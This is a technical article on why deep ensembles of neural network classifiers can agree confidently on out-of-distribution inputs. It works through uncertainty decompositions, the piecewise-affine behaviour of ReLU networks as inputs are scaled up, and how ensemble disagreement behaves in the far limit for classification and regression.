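# Why neural network ensembles can agree confidently far from their training data

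## What an ensemble's disagreement measures

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights until these probabilities fit a set of labelled examples. The probabilities tend to be overconfident, and they are a poor indicator of when an input resembles nothing in the training set. A common remedy is the deep ensemble, in which the user trains several networks of one architecture on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. When these networks, called the members of the ensemble, disagree, the user takes their disagreement as a sign that the training data did not determine the answer.

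This remedy is incomplete because all the members can give the same wrong answer with high confidence. They sometimes do so on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. Explaining why requires being precise about what the spread of their answers measures.

### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a cheaper alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which place a probability distribution over the weights and are harder to train. Their default is five members. Each member starts from its own random weights and goes through the whole training set in its own shuffled order. Each minimises a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones; the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use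 already qualifies. For an input x, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the M members' probabilities:

p̄(x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(x)

The older practice in statistics is bagging, where each ensemble member trains on a bootstrap sample, drawn from the training set with replacement. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks worse. So they trained every member on the full set and varied only the starting weights and the order of the examples. They did this for performance, but it also means that the members' disagreement reflects those two sources of randomness, not differences in which examples they saw.

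### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Take regression first, where the target is a number. Each member outputs a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for the input. If the ensemble is an equal mixture of these M Gaussians, and μ̄ is the average of the means, the variance of the mixture is (1/M) Σₘ (σₘ² + μₘ²) − μ̄². Regrouping the terms gives

total variance = (1/M) Σₘ σₘ² + (1/M) Σₘ (μₘ − μ̄)²

The average of the members' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the outcome that more data would not remove. The variance of their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge that more data could reduce.

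Classification has a matching split, which Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, set out in their survey of the field. It uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c) summed over the classes c, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + mutual information

The average entropy of the members' predictions represents the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The remainder, called mutual information, represents the epistemic part and is zero when all members predict the same probabilities.

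Some numbers help here. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and five members, and measure entropy in bits.

| Members' probabilities for A | Average | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 from all five | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.99 from three, 0.01 from two | 0.598 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| 0.598 from all five | 0.598 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

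The split ensemble and the one whose members are all uncertain make the same averaged prediction for different reasons. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare them to doctors who contradict one another and doctors who all decline to diagnose. The decomposition is designed to separate these two cases, and it does that well.

The problem is in the top row, where both parts are close to zero. The calculation uses only the five outputs, so the row is the same for a clear photograph of A and for an object absent from every member's training data, provided the members respond to it alike. Changing the formula does not help. Gillis and Trappenberg report that mutual information can come out too low when members give diffuse but different predictions, and some researchers prefer to average a divergence over all pairs of members. But those pairwise measures are also zero when the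 members' predictions coincide.

### An error that all members share

For squared error the limitation is a short piece of algebra, which Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out long before deep ensembles. Let f be the true value at some input, vₘ the output of member m, and v̄ the average output. Write each member's error as

vₘ − f = (vₘ − v̄) + (v̄ − f)

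Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is 2(v̄ − f) times the average of (vₘ − v̄), and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. This leaves

(1/M) Σₘ (vₘ − f)² = (v̄ − f)² + (1/M) Σₘ (vₘ − v̄)²

In words, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. People usually cite this identity because it guarantees that the averaged prediction is at least as accurate as the members are on average. The error of the mean depends on f, but the variance does not. Adding the same constant to every member's output leaves the variance unchanged, however wrong the ensemble becomes.

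Suppose the true value is 10 and the ensemble's members predict 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. The variance of their predictions is 0.004, but the squared error of their mean is 64. Anyone who saw only the variance would think the prediction was excellent.

Large disagreement always means that at least some members have large errors, because (v̄ − f)² cannot be negative and the variance is therefore a lower bound on the members' average squared error. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data. They trained five small networks to approximate a square wave and repeatedly added whichever of 800 random candidate examples the networks disagreed on most. The resulting ensemble generalised clearly better than one trained on random examples. Already in this early work on ensembles, they noted that low disagreement need not imply low error, and that strongly biased networks will implement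 similar functions and agree even outside the training set.

This form of the identity applies to squared error and arithmetic averaging. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) proved counterparts for other losses, including cross-entropy, in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, but each loss needs its own way of combining the members' predictions. Cross-entropy needs a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, whereas a deep ensemble takes the arithmetic mean. In these decompositions too, the disagreement term depends on the members' predictions and not on the true label.

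When a regression ensemble's epistemic estimate leaves out an error that the networks share, the error shows up in the noise estimate instead. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trained a deep ensemble on a one-dimensional curve that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and runs smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. Regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations, so they all missed the curve on the left in much the same way. Their means agreed there, and the epistemic estimate stayed low. Each network accounted for its own errors by predicting a larger noise variance, so the ensemble predicted high noise in a region that had almost none. This happened inside the range of the training data. Outside that range, the networks have no errors to learn from, so there is no particular reason for their noise estimates to increase where they are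 wrong.

### The randomness of training and the randomness of data

Disagreement, then, covers only the part of the error that varies from member to member. But a trained network could vary for two reasons. A different random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the shuffling) would have produced different weights, and so would a different sample of training data. For a prediction ŷ made from data D with seed s, the law of total variance separates them:

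Var(ŷ) = average over D of [variance over s] + variance over D of [average over s]

A deep ensemble trains all its members on the same dataset D, so their disagreement can be used to estimate the seed term for that dataset, but not the term that comes from variation in D.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much this omission matters for classifiers. They took a frequentist approach, examining how predictions would change if the whole procedure were repeated. They reweighted the training examples at random to imitate fresh samples of data, trained a full ensemble on each reweighted set, and split the resulting mutual information into a part due to the data and a part due to the seeds. They did this for the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a set of 900 skin-lesion photographs, and a collection of news articles. On average, the data part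 was between 0.21 and 0.55 times the size of the seed part. The mutual information of an ordinary deep ensemble was between 83% and 94% of the seed part, and its ranking of test inputs by uncertainty correlated with the seed part's ranking at 0.87 or above.

The ensemble therefore captures the randomness of training but not the variability of the data sample. Jain and Bates think this explains why ensembles work, because training randomness was the larger of the two on their tasks. That seems fair for their test inputs, which came from the same datasets as the training examples, but it is less convincing for inputs further from the training data. Their theorem linking the reweighting estimate to the ideal Bayesian quantity assumes that some setting of the network's weights reproduces the true probabilities, and neither part of the split includes an error common to all seeds and all samples.

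Jiménez and colleagues emphasise that an ensemble can underestimate epistemic uncertainty. On their synthetic curve, a ten-member ensemble gave a lower estimate than a reference built from 20 independent datasets and ten initialisations. They advise treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound on the reducible uncertainty.

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate. *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026) compares ensembles that change the seed and resample the graph with ensembles that change only the seed. As synthetic graphs grew from 500 to 10,000 nodes, the resampling ensembles' estimates of epistemic uncertainty fell by 61% to 94%, depending on the architecture, while the seed-only ensembles showed no such decrease.

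### Why uncertainty should grow away from the data

None of this says yet what a good estimate would look like far from the training inputs. The standard picture comes from the Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel k(x, x′) sets how closely the values at two inputs vary together. With a distance-based kernel such as

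k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

neighbouring inputs have similar values, and the connection fades over a length ℓ. Before any data, the variance is s² everywhere. After observing outcomes at n training inputs, with noise variance τ², the variance of the function at a new input x is

v(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

where K holds the kernel values between training inputs and the vector k(x) holds those between x and each training input. The subtracted term is the reduction that the data bring about. As x moves away from all of them, every entry of k(x) goes to zero and the variance climbs back to s². With a single training input, s² = 1 and τ² = 0.01, the variance is about 0.01 at that input, 0.64 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at 2ℓ. The observed outcomes do not enter the formula at all. Only the positions of the inputs matter.

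The return to s² follows from the kernel, which is an assumption. Heiss and colleagues likewise note that, for classifiers, someone who knew the true logits (the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities) were linear in the input could justify high confidence well beyond the data in certain directions. Without such knowledge, the sensible default is for uncertainty to rise with distance from the data.

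An ensemble has no counterpart to k(x). Near the training data, the loss pushes the members toward similar predictions. Elsewhere it places no direct constraint on them, and their spread depends on how differently their random starting weights lead them to extrapolate. Often they spread out, but not enough. Heiss and colleagues give an example in which the members' logits diverge outside the data too slowly to keep the averaged prediction from being overconfident. Their method multiplies the members' deviations from the mean logit by a constant chosen on held-out data. This can correct a spread that is too small, but it has no effect where the members coincide, because their deviations are zero.

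### Three senses of "far"

The phrase "far from the training data" covers several situations that have little in common.

An input can be far from the training data simply because its values are large. Multiplying every pixel in a familiar image of a digit by larger and larger numbers, such as 1,000 and then a million, increases its distance from the training set without bound but leaves its content the same.

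An input can also combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, then a cow on sand is new, even though cows and sand each appear many times in the training data and the pixel values are ordinary.

An input's content can also be new while its numerical values stay in their normal range. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this case with images of letters for an ensemble trained on handwritten digits, and pictures of objects for one trained on photographed house numbers. The entropy of the averaged prediction rose as they added members, as desired. But among the letters, the members agreed most on "I", which looks like a 1.

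Ensemble members agree for different reasons in the three cases. Under scaling, agreement depends on the shape of the function that a network computes along a ray to infinity. With a new combination, it depends on which of the available features the members have learned to rely on, and whether they all rely on the same one. With new content, it depends on whether the layers that condense an image into features preserve the difference between the new object and a familiar one. A fix for one case may therefore not help with the others. Capping a network's confidence at infinity does not fix overconfidence on the letter "I", and even a Gaussian process over raw pixels would assign that letter a low variance if some training image of a 1 were close to it.

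## Why a ReLU network grows certain as its input is scaled up

As an input is scaled up and moves away from the training data, a single ReLU network's confidence tends to 1 in almost every direction. This follows from the shape of the functions that ReLU networks compute, regardless of how the network was trained.

### A patchwork of affine functions

A ReLU unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called the bias, and outputs max(0, z). A classifier with two hidden layers of these units computes its logits as

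f(x) = W₃ max(0, W₂ max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where each W is a matrix of weights, each b is a vector of biases, and the maximum acts on every entry separately. Now fix an input and record which units are on, meaning that their z is positive. Let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Every maximum then becomes a multiplication:

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃ = Vx + a

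Here V = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, with one row per class, and a collects the bias terms. Extra layers only make the product longer. All inputs with the same pattern of on and off units share the same V and a, so the network is a single affine function on that set of inputs, which is called a linear region.

A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns of active and inactive units, so it has finitely many regions. Each unit in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and n of these boundaries produce at most 2^n regions, all convex, as *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) sets out. Within each of these regions, the second layer's z values are affine in x, so its units also cut along flat boundaries. Every region of the network is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which makes it convex. Convolutions, residual connections, pooling and leaky ReLU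 units all keep the function piecewise affine, so this description covers many ordinary image classifiers.

A network with one input and two hidden units is small enough to work out by hand. Let the units output max(0, x) and max(0, 1 − x), and let the logit of class A exceed that of class B by

g(x) = 0.5 max(0, x) − max(0, 1 − x)

This gap equals x − 1 when x is below 0, 1.5x − 1 when x is between 0 and 1, and 0.5x when x is above 1. Only three of the four possible on/off patterns occur, because the two units are never both off.

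### A ray ends in one region

For any input x, the scaled copies tx with t ≥ 0 form a ray from the origin. A convex region that contains two points of the ray also contains every point between them, so each region meets the ray in a single interval or not at all. Finitely many of these intervals cover the whole ray, which is unbounded, so at least one of them must be unbounded too. The ray therefore stays in one region beyond some value of t. The same argument works for a half-line that starts anywhere else.

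In a network with one hidden layer, scaling the input x by t gives a hidden unit with weights w and bias b the value t⟨w, x⟩ + b, where ⟨w, x⟩ is the dot product. For large t, the bias is too small to affect the sign. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) uses this in one of its proofs, dividing a network's output by t and letting t grow. The limit is a sum of terms aₖ max(0, ⟨wₖ, x⟩), where aₖ is the output weight of unit k, and it contains no hidden biases. The hidden biases therefore influence where the ray tx enters its last linear region, but not how steeply the output rises there.

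### From linear logits to certainty

In the last region the logit of class k is t⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, where vₖ is the k-th row of V. Let c be the class with the largest slope ⟨vₖ, x⟩. Its lead over class k is

gₖ(t) = t⟨v_c − vₖ, x⟩ + a_c − aₖ

and softmax turns these leads into the probability

p_c(tx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−gₖ(t))), summed over all k other than c

Every lead has a positive coefficient on t, so as t grows, every exponential shrinks to zero and the probability of c tends to 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that this holds for almost every x. The exceptions are directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope, which have measure zero.

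In the small network above, the gap is 0.5t along the ray through x = 1, once t exceeds 1.

| t | Logit gap | Confidence in A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

Nothing about the evidence has improved between the first row and the last. The network applies the same formula to a larger number.

Scaling up an input can also change which class the network predicts. At x = 0.5 the gap is −0.25, so the network gives B a slightly higher probability than A. Multiplying that input by 40 raises the probability of A to nearly 1. Another network trained on the same data could have a different class with the steepest logit, so members of an ensemble could assign high probability to different classes.

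### Identical rows

The theorem assumes that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. If the rows of the two leading classes were identical, the gap between their logits would stay constant along the ray, and neither class's probability could approach 1. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it, unless the network's output is constant.

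However, the network's output can stay constant as the input is scaled up. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) notes that some inputs can switch off an entire layer. V is then zero, so all its rows are identical.

An experiment in *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often this happens in very small problems. They fitted x² with 15 networks that had one input and between 4 and 128 hidden GELUs, a smooth relative of the ReLU that also switches off for very negative z. In 14 of the networks, the output grew without bound in both directions. In the other, every input weight ended up positive, so all the units switched off for very negative inputs and the output returned to a constant. If the signs were random, four units would all share a sign one time in eight, and 64 units practically never would. With thousands of units and many inputs,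 the assumption looks safe in most directions, although nobody has a way to guarantee it or enforce its opposite during training.

### Inputs that cannot grow

The other assumption, that the input can grow without limit, is more restrictive. Confidence can't get arbitrarily close to 1 without it, but pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1. A ray through an image leaves that range after a finite distance, possibly long before the network's confidence is close to 1.

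Hein and colleagues scaled up images of uniform random noise and recorded the smallest factor that brought a network to 99.9% confidence. The median over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for the house numbers of SVHN. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers projected them back into that range, at least 98.7% still received more than 95% confidence on every dataset. The networks were plainly overconfident about these projected images, but the theorem does not explain why, because the images are no longer scaled copies of the original noise. At a factor of 28, for example, projection sets about 96% of the pixel values to their maximum, which makes a nearly white picture.

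The evidence suggests that networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar photographs of ordinary brightness than on familiar ones. Detection of unfamiliar inputs is commonly measured by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Chance is 50%, and softmax confidence would score below that if it simply rose with novelty. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) reports that softmax confidence alone scores between 75% and 99% across datasets and architectures.

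Pearce and colleagues start from the feature vector z in the last hidden layer. Ignoring biases, the logit of class i is ‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ, where wᵢ holds that class's weights and θᵢ is the angle between wᵢ and z. If z gets longer without changing direction, the gaps between logits widen. Scaling up an input eventually lengthens z, but unfamiliar images tend to produce a shorter z because they lack the patterns that the network's filters respond to. Pearce and colleagues attribute most of the remaining detection failures to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of familiar ones, and fewer to extrapolation.

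Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that feature vectors also became shorter when they rotated digits or added noise to photographs. As the features shrank, the biases dominated and the predictions drifted toward the class frequencies of the training set, which usually made them uncertain. The predictions moved away from those frequencies for digits altered by an adversarial attack and for faces covered in impulse noise, where the features grew longer.

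The theorem therefore matters most where inputs have no natural upper limit, as in tables of measurements. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care from 588 features of patients' records. To imitate corrupted data, they multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 across the whole test set, and repeated this for 100 features per model. With a good uncertainty estimate, the corrupted records should become easier to detect as the factor rises. For most of the models, the AUROC for detecting them fell well below chance, meaning that the corrupted records tended to receive more confident predictions than the real ones. Multiplying a single feature moves the input along a half-line parallel to one axis, so the argument about regions applies unchanged.

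### How soon the straight line begins

Having finitely many regions guarantees that a network eventually becomes affine, but not how soon. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that along any ray tv, the slope of a trained network approaches a constant β, which depends on the training data and the direction. The slope converges at rate 1/t, so getting within ε of β takes a distance proportional to 1/ε.

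The proof covers networks with one hidden layer and squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide and gradient descent takes infinitesimal steps. A deep classifier with a softmax output is quite different. But the experiments also varied depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and a straight line fitted to the predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99. The predictions often began to straighten close to the training data.

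According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network that fits x² on the interval from −3 to 3 continues to the right as roughly 6x − 9, the tangent at x = 3. At x = 6 this line predicts 27, but the true value is 36.

Linear extrapolation is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network recovers a linear target everywhere, given enough data from a distribution that covers every direction from the origin. When they restricted the data to some directions, the errors were much larger.

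### Temperature scaling and the reject option

Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax, with T chosen on held-out data. In the small network, the logit gap becomes 0.5t/T. With T = 10, the network reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at t = 200 instead of t = 20, so confidence still approaches 1 as t grows, only more slowly.

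A reject option lets a classifier abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.999, the small network never abstains beyond t = 13.8, where its logit gap reaches ln 999, or about 6.9. For any other threshold below 1, the network also stops abstaining at a large enough t, with or without a temperature.

Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This is slightly too strong if the output includes the raw logits, since a rule could reject inputs whose logit gaps are larger than any in the training data. The conclusion does hold for every method that treats high confidence as a sign that an input is familiar. A temperature-scaled network was among those that fell below chance when Ulmer and colleagues tested them on corrupted records. Even networks that Hein and colleagues had trained to be unsure about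 noise reached 99.9% confidence once the noise was scaled up far enough.

### A classifier without the problem

The cause is that a ReLU unit's output can grow with its input. Radial basis function networks use units that fade with distance instead. Their logits are

fₖ(x) = Σₗ αₖₗ exp(−γ‖x − xₗ‖²)

where the xₗ are the training inputs, γ sets how quickly each unit fades, and the αₖₗ are learned weights. The exponential has the same form as the Gaussian process kernel in the previous section.

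Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. No exponential exceeds exp(−γr²), so the logits of two classes differ by at most α exp(−γr²), where α is the largest value of Σₗ |αⱼₗ − αₖₗ| over all pairs of classes j and k. When the logits are nearly equal, so are the probabilities. Hein and colleagues turn this into a distance: with K classes, every probability lies within ε of 1/K as soon as

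r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(α / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1, α = 100 and ε = 0.01, the distance is 2.64. At that distance and beyond, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. Weights a hundred times larger would increase the distance only to 3.40, because it depends on α only through its logarithm.

This proves that a classifier can become uncertain far from its data, but not that radial basis function networks classify photographs well. Hein and colleagues described a similar guarantee for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

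### Other units and normalisation layers

Many current networks, including transformers, use GELU units, which output zΦ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A single GELU grows in one direction and flattens in the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that a network of them can grow in both. In one network fitted to x², 34 of the 64 units had positive input weights and produced a slope of 5.50 on the right. The other 30 had negative input weights and produced a slope of −5.93 on the left.

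The confidence of a GELU classifier also tends to 1 as its input is scaled up, because its logits stay within a constant distance of those of a ReLU network with the same weights. GELU(z) and max(0, z) never differ by more than about 0.17, and each layer can magnify an error only by a fixed factor. The gap between the ReLU network's largest logit and the others grows with t, so a bounded difference cannot offset it. Sigmoid and tanh units saturate, so the outputs of networks built from them level off.

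Layer normalisation also stops the growth. It subtracts the mean of a layer's z values from each value and divides by their standard deviation. After the first layer, a scaled input gives z = tW₁x + b₁. For large t the bias becomes negligible, the mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to t, and t cancels. Unless all the entries of W₁x are equal, everything after the normalisation converges to fixed values, including the logits. Batch normalisation does not stop the growth in a trained network, because it uses stored means and variances and is therefore an affine map.

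In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved a version of this for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with squared loss. One layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the output, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed bound at every input. Without one, some training sets make this average grow without limit. In their experiments with finite networks of two 128-unit layers, the outputs of plain networks continued in a straight line outside the training data, while the outputs of networks with a normalisation layer soon levelled off, wherever that layer was placed.

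Rocha and colleagues cite normalisation as one reason why the outputs of the image networks studied by Kang and colleagues drifted toward a constant. Normalisation cannot be the main reason, since Kang and colleagues saw similar trends in networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation and no normalisation. Their images became less like the training data without increasing in magnitude, and the features shrank in all three types of network.

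A network can also remain confident far from its training data when its outputs are bounded. Ziomek and colleagues caution that bounded extrapolation need not be correct, and their bound limits the size of the output without pulling the logits toward equality. If the gap between two classes' logits levels off at 5, the network remains 99.3% confident however far the input moves along that ray.

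## What happens to an ensemble's disagreement in the same limit

A single ReLU classifier becomes certain as its input is scaled up, but an ensemble could still show uncertainty if its members became certain of different classes. The averaged confidence would then stay low and the mutual information high. Far enough out, an ensemble's usual uncertainty scores depend almost entirely on how many members favour each class.

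### Scores that stop changing

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved that four scores converge to fixed values when one feature of an input grows without bound while the others stay fixed. The scores are the highest class probability, the predictive entropy H(p̄), the mutual information, and the class variance, which is the variance of the members' probabilities for a class, averaged over all classes. The theorem covers any collection of ReLU networks, including the variants of a single network that dropout produces by switching off random units at test time.

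By the argument about regions, each member eventually stays in one linear region as feature d is multiplied by a growing factor t. In that region, the gap between any two logits is a linear function of t. Each gap grows, falls or stays constant, and in all three cases the softmax probabilities approach a limit. The four scores are continuous functions of the members' probabilities, so they approach limits too.

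Ulmer and Cinà assume that the matrix V of each member's last region has no zero entries. The argument just given doesn't need this assumption, but they use it for a stronger claim, that the gradient of each score with respect to the whole input vanishes, so small changes to any feature stop mattering. That claim also requires one class to have a steeper logit than all the others. If the logits are x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, for example, no entry of V is zero, but the gap between the logits is 2x₂, so the prediction stays just as sensitive to x₂ however large x₁ becomes. Such exact ties should be rare in trained networks, so their omission of this condition matters little in practice.

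They illustrated the theorem on half-moons, a toy dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents in the plane. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 25 units on 500 points, then mapped each score, and the size of its gradient, well beyond the crescents. A single network had large open-ended areas of constant confidence. The class variance of an ordinary ensemble barely differed between the crescents and the empty space around them. Mutual information distinguished these regions better. It was lowest around the data, but with dropout a band of low values continued into areas without data. This band was weaker for the ordinary ensemble and almost absent for an anchored ensemble, whose training procedure encourages the members to differ.

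The gradients stayed large along the decision boundaries, which extend to infinity. Scaling one feature eventually moves the input away from a boundary unless the boundary is parallel to that feature's axis. Ulmer and Cinà checked how often their assumption failed for one network and found a zero entry in V at about 6.3% of the plotted points, all in the same region.

These boundaries also determine where an ensemble can still disagree. In the outermost regions, each member's boundary is a straight half-line, and half-lines that point in different directions enclose a wedge in which the members predict different classes. Suppose an ensemble has five members, each with a boundary that runs to infinity at two ends, and the five half-lines at each end spread over 10 degrees. Far from the data, the members then disagree in 20 of the 360 degrees and agree in the other 94% of directions. The wedges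 get wider with distance but cover the same share of directions.

### One member, one vote

If one class has the steepest logit in a member's last region, the member's probabilities converge to 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. The member in effect casts a vote. Let q(c) be the share of members that vote for class c. In the limit the averaged prediction is simply q, so the confidence is the largest q(c), and with C classes the class variance is

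(1/C) Σ q(c)(1 − q(c))

Each member's entropy is zero, so the mutual information equals the predictive entropy, −Σ q(c) log q(c). With five members and two classes, it can take only three values.

| Votes | Confidence | Class variance | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

A single member that disagrees is therefore enough to give a clear warning. If all members agree, every measure of uncertainty falls to its lowest possible value, below what the ensemble assigns to most real test inputs, so an extremely large input can rank as more familiar than real data. This may be one reason most models in the intensive-care study ranked corrupted records as more familiar than real ones.

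The theorem does not determine how often the votes coincide. If each member picked one of ten classes at random, five members would be unanimous once in 10,000 inputs. Trained members are far from random. If each independently dissented from a common choice with probability 0.1, five members would be unanimous about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and twenty members only 12% of the time. A larger ensemble would therefore largely solve the problem if members dissented independently.

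But members that learn the same features or share an architecture do not dissent independently. Suppose that no member dissents on half of the inputs, and that each member dissents independently with probability 0.2 on the other half. The average rate of dissent is still 0.1, but five members are now unanimous 66% of the time, and fifty members are unanimous 50% of the time. Adding members helps only on inputs where some of them would vote differently.

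### Logits that separate while the probabilities meet

Members can predict the same class even as their logits move apart. For example, three members might have logit gaps of 0.3t, 0.5t and 0.8t in favour of class A.

| | t = 2 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gaps | 0.6, 1.0, 1.6 | 6, 10, 16 |
| Variance of the gaps | 0.17 | 16.9 |
| Probabilities of A | 0.65, 0.73, 0.83 | 0.998, 0.99995, 0.9999999 |
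| Variance of the probabilities | 0.0058 | 0.0000013 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.015 | 0.0008 |

The variance of the gaps increases a hundredfold, because it is proportional to t², while the variance of the probabilities falls by a factor of more than 4,000. The softmax turns gaps of 6 and 16 into almost the same probability, so the ensemble members still disagree in their logits when their outputs are nearly identical.

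Measuring disagreement on the logits instead would not reliably identify novel inputs. The variance of the logits would rise along this ray, but it would also rise for a high-contrast picture of a familiar object, if the contrast moves the image outward along a similar ray.

### Regression without a softmax

A regression network has no softmax to compress its outputs. Beyond the last kink of every member, the output of member m along a ray is a straight line, vₘ(t) = sₘt + cₘ, and the variance across members is

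t² Var(s) + 2t Cov(s, c) + Var(c)

Unless all the slopes are equal, the standard deviation of the predictions eventually grows in proportion to t, so the ensemble becomes less certain with distance, as it should. How useful this is depends on how quickly the error grows, which depends on the target function as much as on the networks.

Suppose three members have learned x² on the interval from −3 to 3, all reach 9 at x = 3, and continue beyond it with slopes of 5.7, 6.0 and 6.3. Their mean follows the tangent 6x − 9, so its error is (x − 3)². The standard deviation of their predictions is 0.245(x − 3).

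| x | Standard deviation | Error of the mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.024 | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 9 | 0.08 |
| 13 | 2.4 | 100 | 0.024 |

Just outside the training range, at x = 3.1, the spread is larger than the error. At x = 13 the ensemble predicts 69 with a standard deviation of 2.4, but the true value is 169. Between these two points, the spread increases a hundredfold and the error ten-thousandfold.

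With a linear target of slope β, the error also grows in proportion to t, and the ratio of disagreement to error approaches the standard deviation of the members' slopes divided by |β − s̄|, where s̄ is their mean. If the target fades to zero, β is zero and the ratio approaches the standard deviation divided by |s̄|. In that case, if the slopes all have the same sign and their standard deviation is about a tenth of the size of their mean, the disagreement will be about a tenth of the error.

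The slopes may well be similar. In the idealised networks that Xu and colleagues analysed, the limiting slope depends only on the training data and the direction, so a different seed would not change it. Finite networks keep some variation between seeds, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that variation to match the error.

### Units that saturate

Tanh and sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, so the spread of a tanh ensemble stops growing altogether. In a network with one hidden layer, the output for a large positive x approaches

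b + Σₖ aₖ sign(wₖ)

where b is the output bias and aₖ and wₖ are the output and input weights of unit k. In a deeper network the first layer saturates and every later layer then receives a constant. Each member therefore levels off at its own plateau, and the spread converges to the spread of the plateaus. If the target keeps growing, the error has no limit.

The plateau can be far from the last training value. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, and its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the target is 9 at both edges. At x = 100, such a network is wrong by almost 10,000. Choosing units that match the target function does not always help. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated a tanh function well only if the training range was wide enough, and that they did not extrapolate the other functions tested.

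Materials scientists have run into this problem with networks that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. In *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ensembles of 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 tanh units, on carbon structures such as diamond, graphite and graphene. They formed the ensembles using random starting weights, bootstrap samples, dropout, and snapshots of one network at different stages of training. They then went beyond the training data by computing cold curves, which give a crystal's energy as it is compressed or stretched, and phonon dispersion relations, which describe how vibrations travel through it. The spread of the predictions often levelled off or even fell while the errors grew.

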